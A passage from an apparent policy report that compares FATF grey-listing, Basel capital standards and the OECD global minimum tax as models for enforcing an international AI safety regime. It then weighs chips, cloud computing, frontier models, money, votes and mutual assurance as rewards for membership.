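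The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. The FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October. The other 18 were Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that the FATF also warned Vietnam about slow reform.

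The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024 and kept it there for 28 months while the government worked through an agreed action plan. The reforms passed a preliminary review in June 2026, but inspectors still had to check them on site, according to Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported in mid-October that the FATF considered the plan substantially complete. The FATF removed Monaco two weeks later, according to Brodie (2026), in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*. Monaco was an unusually good candidate for this kind of pressure because its economy depends partly on private banking and it could easily afford the reforms.

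### How banks turn a listing into a cost

Many banks apply stricter checks to grey-listed countries, even though the FATF doesn't ask them to. They do so because they could face large fines at home for handling criminal money, and they treat a listing as a sign of higher risk.

Suppose a New York bank earns $50,000 a year by processing dollar payments for a small foreign bank. After the foreign bank's country is listed, checking those payments costs the New York bank an extra $80,000 a year, so it closes the account. The foreign bank's customers then have to find a slower or more expensive way to pay for imports. If the account had earned $5 million a year, the New York bank would have paid for the checks and kept the account. This is why a listing should hurt small economies more than large ones, even if every bank applies the same rule to every country.

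Governments do give banks some encouragement to take the FATF's position into account. The US Treasury tells American institutions to consider it when they review their policies. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to include the grey list in their risk assessments, but notes that the FATF does not call for stricter checks. The EU goes further and requires extra checks on countries on its own list, which largely follows the FATF's.

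This way of imposing costs has a political advantage. In a book Zerden reviewed, the political scientist Julia Morse pointed out that a listed government can't lobby the FATF to stop the banks, because the banks make their own decisions. Local bankers may then press their own government to reform, as Morse found they did in Thailand and the Philippines.

### How much a listing costs

The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by Kida and Paetzold (2021), two researchers at the International Monetary Fund. They used quarterly data from emerging and developing countries for 2000 to 2017. Their main analysis covered 81 countries, 28 of which had been listed.

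Many things besides a listing affect foreign investment, such as American interest rates, commodity prices and a country's credit rating. Counting variants and combinations of these, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible variables, far too many to include at once. They used lasso, a machine learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction, once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted a listing. They then estimated the effect of a listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable selected in either run. The second run matters because leaving out a variable closely tied to listing could bias the result, even if that variable predicted inflows only weakly.

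They found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 percent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $40 billion a year would therefore receive about $760 million less foreign capital per quarter around the time of its listing.

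That estimate is probably too high. It covers the three quarters before the announcement and the three after it, and when Kida and Paetzold narrowed this to one quarter on each side, the fall was 4.8 percent. The weaknesses that get a country listed may also put investors off directly. A bad evaluation becomes public before the listing, so some of the fall could be a response to the evaluation.

Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, used a similar method but also looked for a sudden change on the publication date, to try to separate the effect of the listing from what investors already knew. They estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the same country. Inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after a country left the list. They suggest that banks find it easier to end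 a relationship than to rebuild one.

Others doubt that blacklisting has any general effect. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks moved resources away from listed states. Kida and Paetzold put her estimate at a 15 to 16 percent fall in bank inflows, based on 39 countries, ten of them listed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this explanation. They later repeated Morse's analysis with about four times as many observations, and the effect almost disappeared. They first enlarged the sample by dropping the economic controls, which had many missing values. The effect didn't return when they filled in the missing values statistically instead. They suggest that banks have better information than the list provides, because banks can buy detailed risk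 profiles of individual clients.

A listing probably reduces inflows to some countries, but by considerably less than 7.6 percent of GDP. In the newest estimate, the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital.

### Laws on paper

Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. This could be true even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about the financial effects, because officials may change the law out of fear of losses that would never have come. Such a threat works only as long as people believe it, so it would be a weak basis for AI rules that a government had strong reasons to resist. That government would look closely at what had happened to others that resisted.

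Passing a law is also a shallow form of compliance. Neither Morse nor Lagarda and Verastegui tested whether listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial reform. Algeria, which the FATF last listed in October 2024, has now left the grey list for the third time, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF*. Stricter standards may explain some repeat listings, but so could reforms that lapse once the pressure ends.

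Financial rules can harm people who have nothing to do with money laundering. According to the online journal Just Security, grey-listing in Africa leads donors and banks to treat whole countries as high-risk, which can slow or stop aid payments. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that new international banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis were associated with significant falls in exports, because banks in large economies cut back the credit that pays for trade with weaker economies.

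### Powerful members

Nearly all the countries on the list in 2025 were in the Global South, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Poorer states often have weaker regulators, so this doesn't prove bias. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that wealth and size were the main factors in how well countries complied. Good relations with the United States give limited protection. Morse counted at least eighteen official American allies that had been on the list, and Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have both been on it. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors.

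But the FATF has not listed any of the largest powers in recent years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FATF removed it from leadership and advisory roles, and suspended its membership the next year. Russia was on the FATF's original blacklist from 2000 to 2002, but the FATF has not listed it since the invasion.

The United States is the clearest test, because the FATF seemed to change American law but failed to make the change last. In 2016 its evaluators criticised the United States for letting people own companies anonymously. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and the FATF raised the relevant American rating in 2024. The Treasury then exempted American companies in 2025. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. *Beneficial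 ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that banks had hoped to use the database of owners to check their customers. On this point, then, the government was acting against the wishes of the firms that are supposed to press for compliance.

Around the start of December, the FATF published its next evaluation of the United States jointly with two regional bodies, based on a visit in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that the evaluation found the country falling short in countering money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) identifies company ownership and the regulation of professionals outside finance as the main gaps. The United States received the lowest rating for ownership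 transparency and must now report back under "enhanced follow-up", according to Pycraft's blog post *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026).

Rich countries often receive enhanced follow-up, which is not a listing. Even listing the United States might have little effect, because banks can stop dealing with a small country's banks to avoid trouble with American regulators, but no bank with international business can do without the dollar.

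### The Basel Committee

Central bankers from ten leading economies set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. It now has members from 28 jurisdictions. Its charter states that its decisions have no legal force.

The committee's best-known rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. Under the basic standard, a bank needs $8 of capital for every $100 of loans, after adjusting each loan for its risk. More capital makes a bank less likely to fail and spread losses to others. But it can make lending more expensive, so if a country adopts strict rules alone, its banks may lose business to foreign banks. This is the free-riding problem from the ten-state example, with banks in place of AI developers.

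Access to markets helped bring about the first Basel agreement on bank capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard, and it was clear that they might apply it to foreign banks operating in New York and London. Japan, whose banks depended on both cities, joined the negotiations, and the Basel Committee reached its first agreement in 1988. Around a hundred countries outside the committee have since adopted at least part of its rules. Investors and rating agencies use the Basel ratios to compare banks, so a bank from a country that ignores the rules may pay more to borrow.

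Since 2012, members have also reviewed one another's rules and published grades. Governments have often corrected their rules during a review to get a better grade. But in 2014 the reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, partly because it exempted many derivative contracts between banks and ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU faced no penalty and has kept the exemption. Peer review therefore seems to work best when a government doesn't much mind changing the rule in question.

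The last part of the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis has gone worse. Large banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and some models produced very low figures. In 2017 the committee agreed that a bank must count at least 72.5 percent of the figure the standard method gives. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-adjusted loans and its own model gives $60 billion, the bank must count $72.5 billion once the limit is fully in force. At 8 percent, its required capital rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

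Members were to start applying the package in 2022, later postponed to 2023 because of the pandemic. At the start of 2026, the position was:

| | Adoption of the 2017 package |
|---|---|
| EU | Most of it since January 2025; the rules on trading risk postponed to January 2027 |
| UK | Start postponed to January 2027, and to 2028 for banks' own models of trading risk |
| US | No final rule; regulators preparing a replacement for a plan proposed in 2023 |

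The American plan of 2023 would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. The banks campaigned hard against it, and regulators retreated. Britain then delayed its own rules, citing uncertainty about American plans, and the EU postponed its trading rules so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage. No government had left the agreement, but each was waiting for the others, and the United States, with the largest financial market, had the most influence over how long they waited.

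An AI regime that relied on peer review could have the same problem. If one leading state delayed a testing rule, the others might delay too, even if they all still supported it.

### The global minimum tax

Countries have long competed for investment by cutting taxes on companies. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they operate. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations. The rules cover groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, and each government puts them into its own law.

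The designers expected some states to refuse. They therefore gave the right to collect any missing tax to one government after another. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a tax haven and pays 5 percent there. It owes €5 million but should pay €15 million, so €10 million is missing. (The actual rules reduce this amount if the company has staff and physical assets in the haven.)

The haven can collect the €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the state where the parent company is based can collect it. If neither does, a backup called the undertaxed profits rule divides the money among the other states that apply it and host the company's operations. The rule divides half the money according to where the company's employees are and half according to where its physical assets are.

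Say the company has 300 employees and €60 million of assets in France, and 100 employees and €40 million of assets in Japan, and that both apply the backup rule. France's share is

½ × 300/400 + ½ × 60/100 = 67.5 percent

| Does the haven collect? | Does the parent's state collect? | Who gets the missing €10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | The haven |
| No | Yes | The parent's state |
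| No | No | France €6.75 million, Japan €3.25 million |

The company pays the same tax in every row. A haven that refuses to join can no longer offer the company a lower bill, and it gives up €10 million of revenue. The backup rule is much better than an ordinary sanction because the states that enforce it collect the revenue. It also avoids the threshold in the ten-state example, where penalties worked only after enough states had joined. If France alone applied the rule, it could in principle claim the whole €10 million.

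The design changed national law. Ireland, which had taxed most company profits at 12.5 percent for two decades, introduced a 15 percent top-up for large groups in 2024. Switzerland did the same that year. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2025, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent. Some of these governments may have wanted the revenue anyway, but they had previously chosen low taxes, and the timing is consistent with their expecting other countries to collect the money if they didn't.

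### The American exemption

The United States helped negotiate the deal under President Biden, but Congress never adopted it, and the existing American minimum tax on companies' foreign profits works differently. Other countries could therefore have used the backup rule to charge American companies extra tax, even on profits earned in the United States if tax credits had reduced the rate there below 15 percent. Many in Congress saw this as foreign governments overruling American tax policy.

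On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill whose Section 899 targeted countries that applied the backup rule or certain other taxes to American companies. The section would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from those countries by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points.

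The other G7 members gave way in June and agreed that groups with American parents should be exempt from both the parent-state rule and the backup rule, and Congress dropped section 899. In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. Other countries with similar tax systems may apply for the same treatment, but only the United States had qualified at that point.

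Much of the minimum tax survives. Companies based outside the United States remain subject to all three ways of collecting it. American companies still have to pay domestic top-up taxes abroad, so in the example the haven could still collect its €10 million from an American group. But if the haven doesn't, France and Japan now get nothing, and only the American tax on foreign profits remains. This gives havens less reason to keep their top-up taxes if most of their large companies are American. The participating governments plan to review the effects by 2029.

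The threat of section 899 worked before the House bill became law. The other governments gave up a legal claim that would have brought them revenue. France and Japan could have gained a few million euros from one company under the backup rule, but an American tax on all their investors could have cost them much more. As with the shipping plan, the United States linked the regime to something its partners valued more.

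### Private caution, peers and automatic claims

The three arrangements differ most in who imposes the cost and what they get for doing it.

| | Who imposes the cost | What it does for them | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF lists | Banks and investors | Reduces their own legal risk | Ended ownership reporting for American companies and stayed off the list |
| Basel reviews | Other regulators, with some pressure from investors | Little, beyond fairer competition | Delayed the last reforms, and others delayed too |
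| Minimum tax | Other countries' tax authorities | Brings in revenue | Obtained an exemption by threatening retaliation |

Once a country's listing is public, banks and other companies can become more cautious about doing business there without any agreement among governments, but nobody controls how cautious they become. Banks may drop an honest importer and keep serving a profitable criminal. Listing countries with weak AI rules would similarly depend on companies, such as cloud providers or insurers, fearing that they would be held responsible for a customer's misuse. Such a list would have little effect on a government laboratory with its own chips.

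Automatic claims are more precise and give governments a reason to enforce them. But they depend on national laws, which legislatures can change under pressure. They also require something that another state can collect. France can collect tax that Bermuda doesn't, but if a state doesn't test a domestic developer's model, France can't run the test without access to the model.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule that lets any importing state test a foreign model at the developer's expense if the home state has not tested it properly. A lax home state would then save its developers nothing on products they sold abroad, and might prefer to do the testing itself and keep the details at home. The rule would not cover models that a developer used only internally or gave only to its home state's army.

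## What an AI regime could offer, and whether outsiders can be kept out

Companies and governments already control most of the club goods an AI regime might offer, including chips, cloud computing and frontier models, so an international body could promise them only with the owners' consent.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to share AI's benefits. A country can share the inputs to AI development, such as compute and expertise, provide access to finished AI systems, or give away part of the money that AI earns. The paper also identifies three motives for sharing: to help poorer economies grow, to let countries develop technology of their own, and to pursue foreign policy goals, such as support for AI governance. The last two motives conflict, because a country that wants independence will prefer benefits it can keep,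 such as chips in its own data centre, while a regime that wants leverage has to offer benefits it can withdraw.

### Why some states put access first

Many proposed agreements would restrict models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded all of them in 2023.

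A high ceiling on compute would let other states catch up with the leaders, which is one reason the United States dislikes the idea. A ceiling below the best existing models would preserve the leaders' advantage, because they would keep systems that nobody else could build. A licence that only experienced developers could obtain would also keep other states behind. A state without frontier AI has little reason to accept limits like these. If the leaders restrain themselves, that state will be safer whether or not it joins the regime, and joining might mean giving up its chance to compete.

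In September 2025, the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including China, Russia and India, declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Xi Jinping has since spoken of preventing a "new historical injustice in AI". This argument may be sound even though China gains from it.

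A regime may at first be able to do without countries that have no frontier developer, because they add little risk. But these countries can host data centres for foreign developers or resell chips to states under export controls, and they may be able to train dangerous models themselves if such models come to need less compute. Leading states therefore have reason to offer them benefits in return for cooperation. The access-first position gives weaker support for unconditional access, because a capable model in a country with few safeguards can harm people elsewhere.

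### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known exchange of technology for restraint. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to other members' help with it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024) found the same kind of incentive in the chemical weapons regime, which supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry.

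Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Most members never seriously tried to build them, but many did not want them, relied on a nuclear-armed ally or feared American pressure. The offer of civilian nuclear technology therefore probably explains only part of the treaty's success.

Suppliers also failed to reserve nuclear trade for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to refuse most nuclear exports to states that did not accept inspections of all their facilities. But in 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt it. India gained access to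 nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. AI suppliers could make the same kind of exception for a state they needed.

Civilian nuclear assistance may also have spread the means to build weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries which received it were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link for some assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). These results have a selection problem, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has more reason to ask for help. Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a civilian programme makes a bomb easier to build but also attracts scrutiny and gives a state more to lose from sanctions. If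 he is right, sharing technology can give suppliers leverage over how it is used.

That leverage depends on the provider keeping its side of the deal. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Inspectors found that Iran kept to the limits at first, but began to breach them as the sanctions tightened. This history would give governments reason to doubt an American offer of chips in return for restraint.

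A further difficulty is that the benefits of AI are harder to separate from its dangers than those of nuclear power. A country can run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without owning an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails. The nearest AI equivalent is access to a model on its developer's servers, which gives users the model's answers but not its parameters. However, the same access can help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon, so the provider still has to monitor how people use it.

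### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an organisation around access. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). In November, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported 38 founding members. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), making China the first state to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

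According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has gone through the text, the organisation is to match members that need AI with suppliers, train people, support open-source development, and coordinate technical standards and rules. It covers only civilian AI. Any state may apply, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

The benefits are real but small. Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, new cooperation centres, and help for 30 countries with a weather-warning system, according to Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. If only the new organisation's 38 founding members used the training places, each would get about 26 a year. But Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans to provide them through bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN, many of whose members have not joined the organisation.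 Countries that can get the training this way would gain little by joining.

Members have to do little in return. They pay annual dues, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and take part in a council that decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority with at least two-thirds of members present. If all 38 ratify, 26 members could hold a vote and 18 of them could carry it. The organisation's purposes include addressing AI's risks together, but its functions don't include inspecting developers or limiting what anyone trains. Like the Paris Agreement, it has attracted many members with shallow commitments.

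China's World AI Cooperation Organization could become more important later. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and setting standards gradually change what governments accept as best practice. He fears that this will make state control of information seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks the organisation mostly repackages help that China was already giving to individual countries. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than their Western rivals, so the organisation could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing.

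### The American offer

The United States runs its own AI export programme. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The government can use loans and diplomacy to support the packages it selects. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. Buyers have to respect export controls, but the programme doesn't require them to adopt common safety rules for frontier AI.

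Washington also leads Pax Silica, a semiconductor initiative whose 24 members include India, according to The Asset. It has used chips to reward diplomatic support as well. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, carries a headline about relaxed chip restrictions for the United Arab Emirates after its support in the Iran conflict.

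Competition between the United States and China helps buyers but weakens any safety condition. Suppose American technology would be worth 5 units to a state that joined a safety regime, and China offered something worth 4 units with no conditions. The state would gain only 1 unit by joining, less than the 2 needed to make testing worthwhile in the ten-state example. If both suppliers required membership, it would gain all 5 units by joining. But the two governments would have to agree on the condition, and each now uses its exports to win partners from the other.

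### Chips and cloud computing

Advanced chips are the most promising material reward because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the great majority of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Because the production chain relies on American technology, the US government can restrict sales even by some foreign companies. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

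The record of American export controls only partly supports the idea that outsiders can be kept out. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that the rules still allowed, and the government restricted those a year later. Smugglers also moved chips through other countries. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad.

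American policy has changed often. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that came close to offering conditional rewards. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips and most other countries a quota, and companies that met security standards could have earned larger allowances. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. New American chip rules followed in November 2026. A government deciding whether to join a regime could not be confident that the reward, or its denial to others, would outlast one American president.

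Even so, China remains short of compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and differences in investment may explain some of the gap. But Epoch AI also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. We would expect both if controls on chipmaking equipment were having an effect.

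Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough for much of what China needs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that they already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Huawei has also designed a system that joins up to 8,192 of the same chips into one large computer, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This can partly make up for weaker chips but uses more electricity. Serving users is generally easier than training a frontier model, so DeepSeek's statement doesn't show that China can do without foreign chips for training.

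The threat to withhold chips is becoming less effective against China, and carrying it out has given China more reason to make its own. The threat could stay effective for longer against other states, because Huawei's chips are scarce and likely to go to Chinese customers first. That would change once Huawei had enough to export. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

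Renting out compute would give a regime more control than selling chips. A state that breaks the rules keeps the chips it has already bought, although they will gradually fall behind newer ones, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day. This is a serious drawback for the customer, particularly if its hospitals or banks come to depend on the service. A shared reserve, like the one for nuclear fuel, might help. The regime could hold computing capacity in several countries and promise it to every member unless an agreed procedure found a serious breach, so that no single supplier could cut a member off over an unrelated dispute.

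Denying a state compute can also reduce safety. According to Asia Society, China is short of chips for safety evaluation as well as for training and running models. A state without enough chips may release its models with less testing.

### Frontier models

The companies that build the best closed models can refuse access to anyone, and their governments can order them to. CEIAS mentions that the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. Access to the best models could improve research, public services and cyberdefence in a state with no developer of its own. A leading state gets much less from a rival's model and would hesitate to rely on it.

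Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit the value of this reward. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House reported in August that it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's. By December, the best open-weight models were still only months behind the best closed ones. Members of a regime would therefore gain only the advantage that its models have over open-weight ones.

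Suppose each month of advantage is worth 0.4 units to a state. With a six-month gap, access to the best model is worth 2.4 units, just above the 2 units needed in the ten-state example. If the gap narrows to four months, access is worth 1.6 units, which is too little for the state to join. Better closed models don't make access more valuable unless the gap also widens.

A regime that capped AI capabilities would have a worse problem. If its members' best models stopped improving while outside developers kept improving theirs, open-weight models would catch up within months, and members would no longer have better models to offer as a reward for joining. To prevent this, the regime would need to bring the main open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, under the same cap.

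Compute remains valuable even to states that can download a model for free, because they still need chips to run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes each. Serving a whole country would take thousands more chips.

The supply of open-weight models might not last. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models. In CEIAS's collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that companies can't charge much for a model that anyone can copy, so they may lack the money to keep competing. Either development would make access to new models a stronger reward, but nobody could recall the models already released.

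Closed models leak too, because a rival can steal the parameters or train its own model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. In April 2026, the United States accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories. A Chinese spokesperson called the claims "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026).

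### Knowledge, money and votes

Safety research makes a poor reward for membership because withholding it harms everyone. If a laboratory finds a way to stop models from helping to make a weapon, members are safer when outsiders use it too. Some knowledge needs protection, such as the details of a test for dangerous capabilities or an unfixed flaw in widely used software. Members could share this knowledge among themselves. Early warning of a software flaw would be useful to every state, including the leading ones, but only until the fix becomes public.

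Money is much easier to withhold. An AI fund modelled on the ozone regime's fund could stop paying any member that broke the rules. Unlike a model, money doesn't lose its appeal when a rival releases something similar for free, though a rival donor can match it. The fund would do little to persuade the United States or China, which would have to provide much of the money. Training officials gives less leverage, because nobody can take back what they have learned.

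A vote on the rules is the only reward the regime itself creates. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). For a small state, a vote may be the only way to influence rules that will affect what it can buy. Leading states already have that influence and may see other members' votes as a threat.

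The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with this by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology. Members elect the other 22, with attention to regional balance. An AI regime could reserve seats in a similar way, but this would repeat the inequality that the access-first states complain about. Even a large share of the votes also gives a state little control over its own safety if the organisation can't limit anyone's AI.

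### Assurance about rivals

A regime would probably benefit the United States and China most by giving each confidence that the other is also holding back. Neither country can get that confidence from anyone else, and money can't replace it.

Suppose that testing by either country gives each of them 1 unit of benefit. The country that tests loses 0.5 units to delay and, if its rival moves ahead, another 2.5 units to the rival. If both test, neither moves ahead, and each is 1.5 units better off than if neither had. A country that skips tests while its rival keeps testing gains 3.5 units. But if the rival notices and stops testing before the first country has built up a lead, both fall back to zero. Both can therefore keep testing without any other reward, as long as each finds out quickly enough what the other is doing.

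Each rival can withdraw its restraint from the other, even though the resulting safety is a public good for everyone else. The two can more easily keep inspection information between themselves. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces and exchanged data. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the warhead limits, but it became harder for either to confirm that the other was doing so. A dispute over Taiwan could end an AI agreement in the same way.

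China and the United States have so far agreed only to talk, and neither has accepted a limit on frontier AI that the other could verify.

### How long the rewards could last

These are rough judgments for a regime founded in 2027, and all of them assume that the main suppliers agree on the conditions.

| Reward | States it could influence | How long it could work | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
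| Chips | Most states, but China less each year | Perhaps until the early 2030s | Large exports of competitive Chinese chips |
| Cloud computing | States without large data centres | About as long as chips | A rival provider with no conditions |
| Frontier models | States without a leading developer | Only while open-weight models stay well behind | A closing gap, or a cap that binds only members |
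| Safety knowledge | All states, slightly | Weeks or months for each warning | Publication |
| Money | Poorer states | As long as donors pay | Donors losing interest |
| A vote | Smaller states | As long as the rules matter | Leading states deciding matters elsewhere |
| Assurance | The United States and China | As long as each can check the other | Secret projects or an unrelated crisis |

A regime would need to combine these rewards, because no single one appeals to both leading and poorer states. Assurance could bring in the United States and China, while reliable access to compute, backed by money, could bring in most other states. If the two leading states agreed first, they could stop undercutting each other's conditions, and compute would become a much stronger inducement for everyone else. If they don't agree, smaller states can keep getting technology from both without accepting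 any limits in return.

Better training methods could shorten the time that a regime can rely on scarce compute to keep its members. If developers learn to build dangerous models with a small fraction of today's compute, a state will need fewer chips from the regime, and the chips it already has will be enough to do harm. The regime therefore has a limited number of years to give its members other reasons to stay.

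## Could breaches be detected in time?

A regime can penalise a breach, withdraw a reward or respond in kind only if it learns of the breach. In the ten-state example, the penalty deterred cheating only if members caught more than about 56 percent of cheats. Members also have to catch cheats early. If inspectors discover a forbidden model a year after its developer finished it, copies may be in many places and the developer will still know how to build another.

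### How much certainty states have demanded

Arms control treaties have never required complete certainty. The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied mainly on satellites for verification, which each side promised not to obstruct, and they limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further and let each superpower station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant breach in time to deny the other side any benefit from it.

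The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar test. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and to do so within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. States have accepted much weaker checks when they thought a breach would matter less. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it.

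Under Nitze's test, the certainty of detection an AI regime needs depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. A state gains very little by reporting an accident late, but it could gain a great deal from a secret project that might produce a decisive lead, so its rivals would want to catch nearly every such project. A large training run usually takes months, so a few weeks' warning might be enough to stop it.

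### What a regime would have to check

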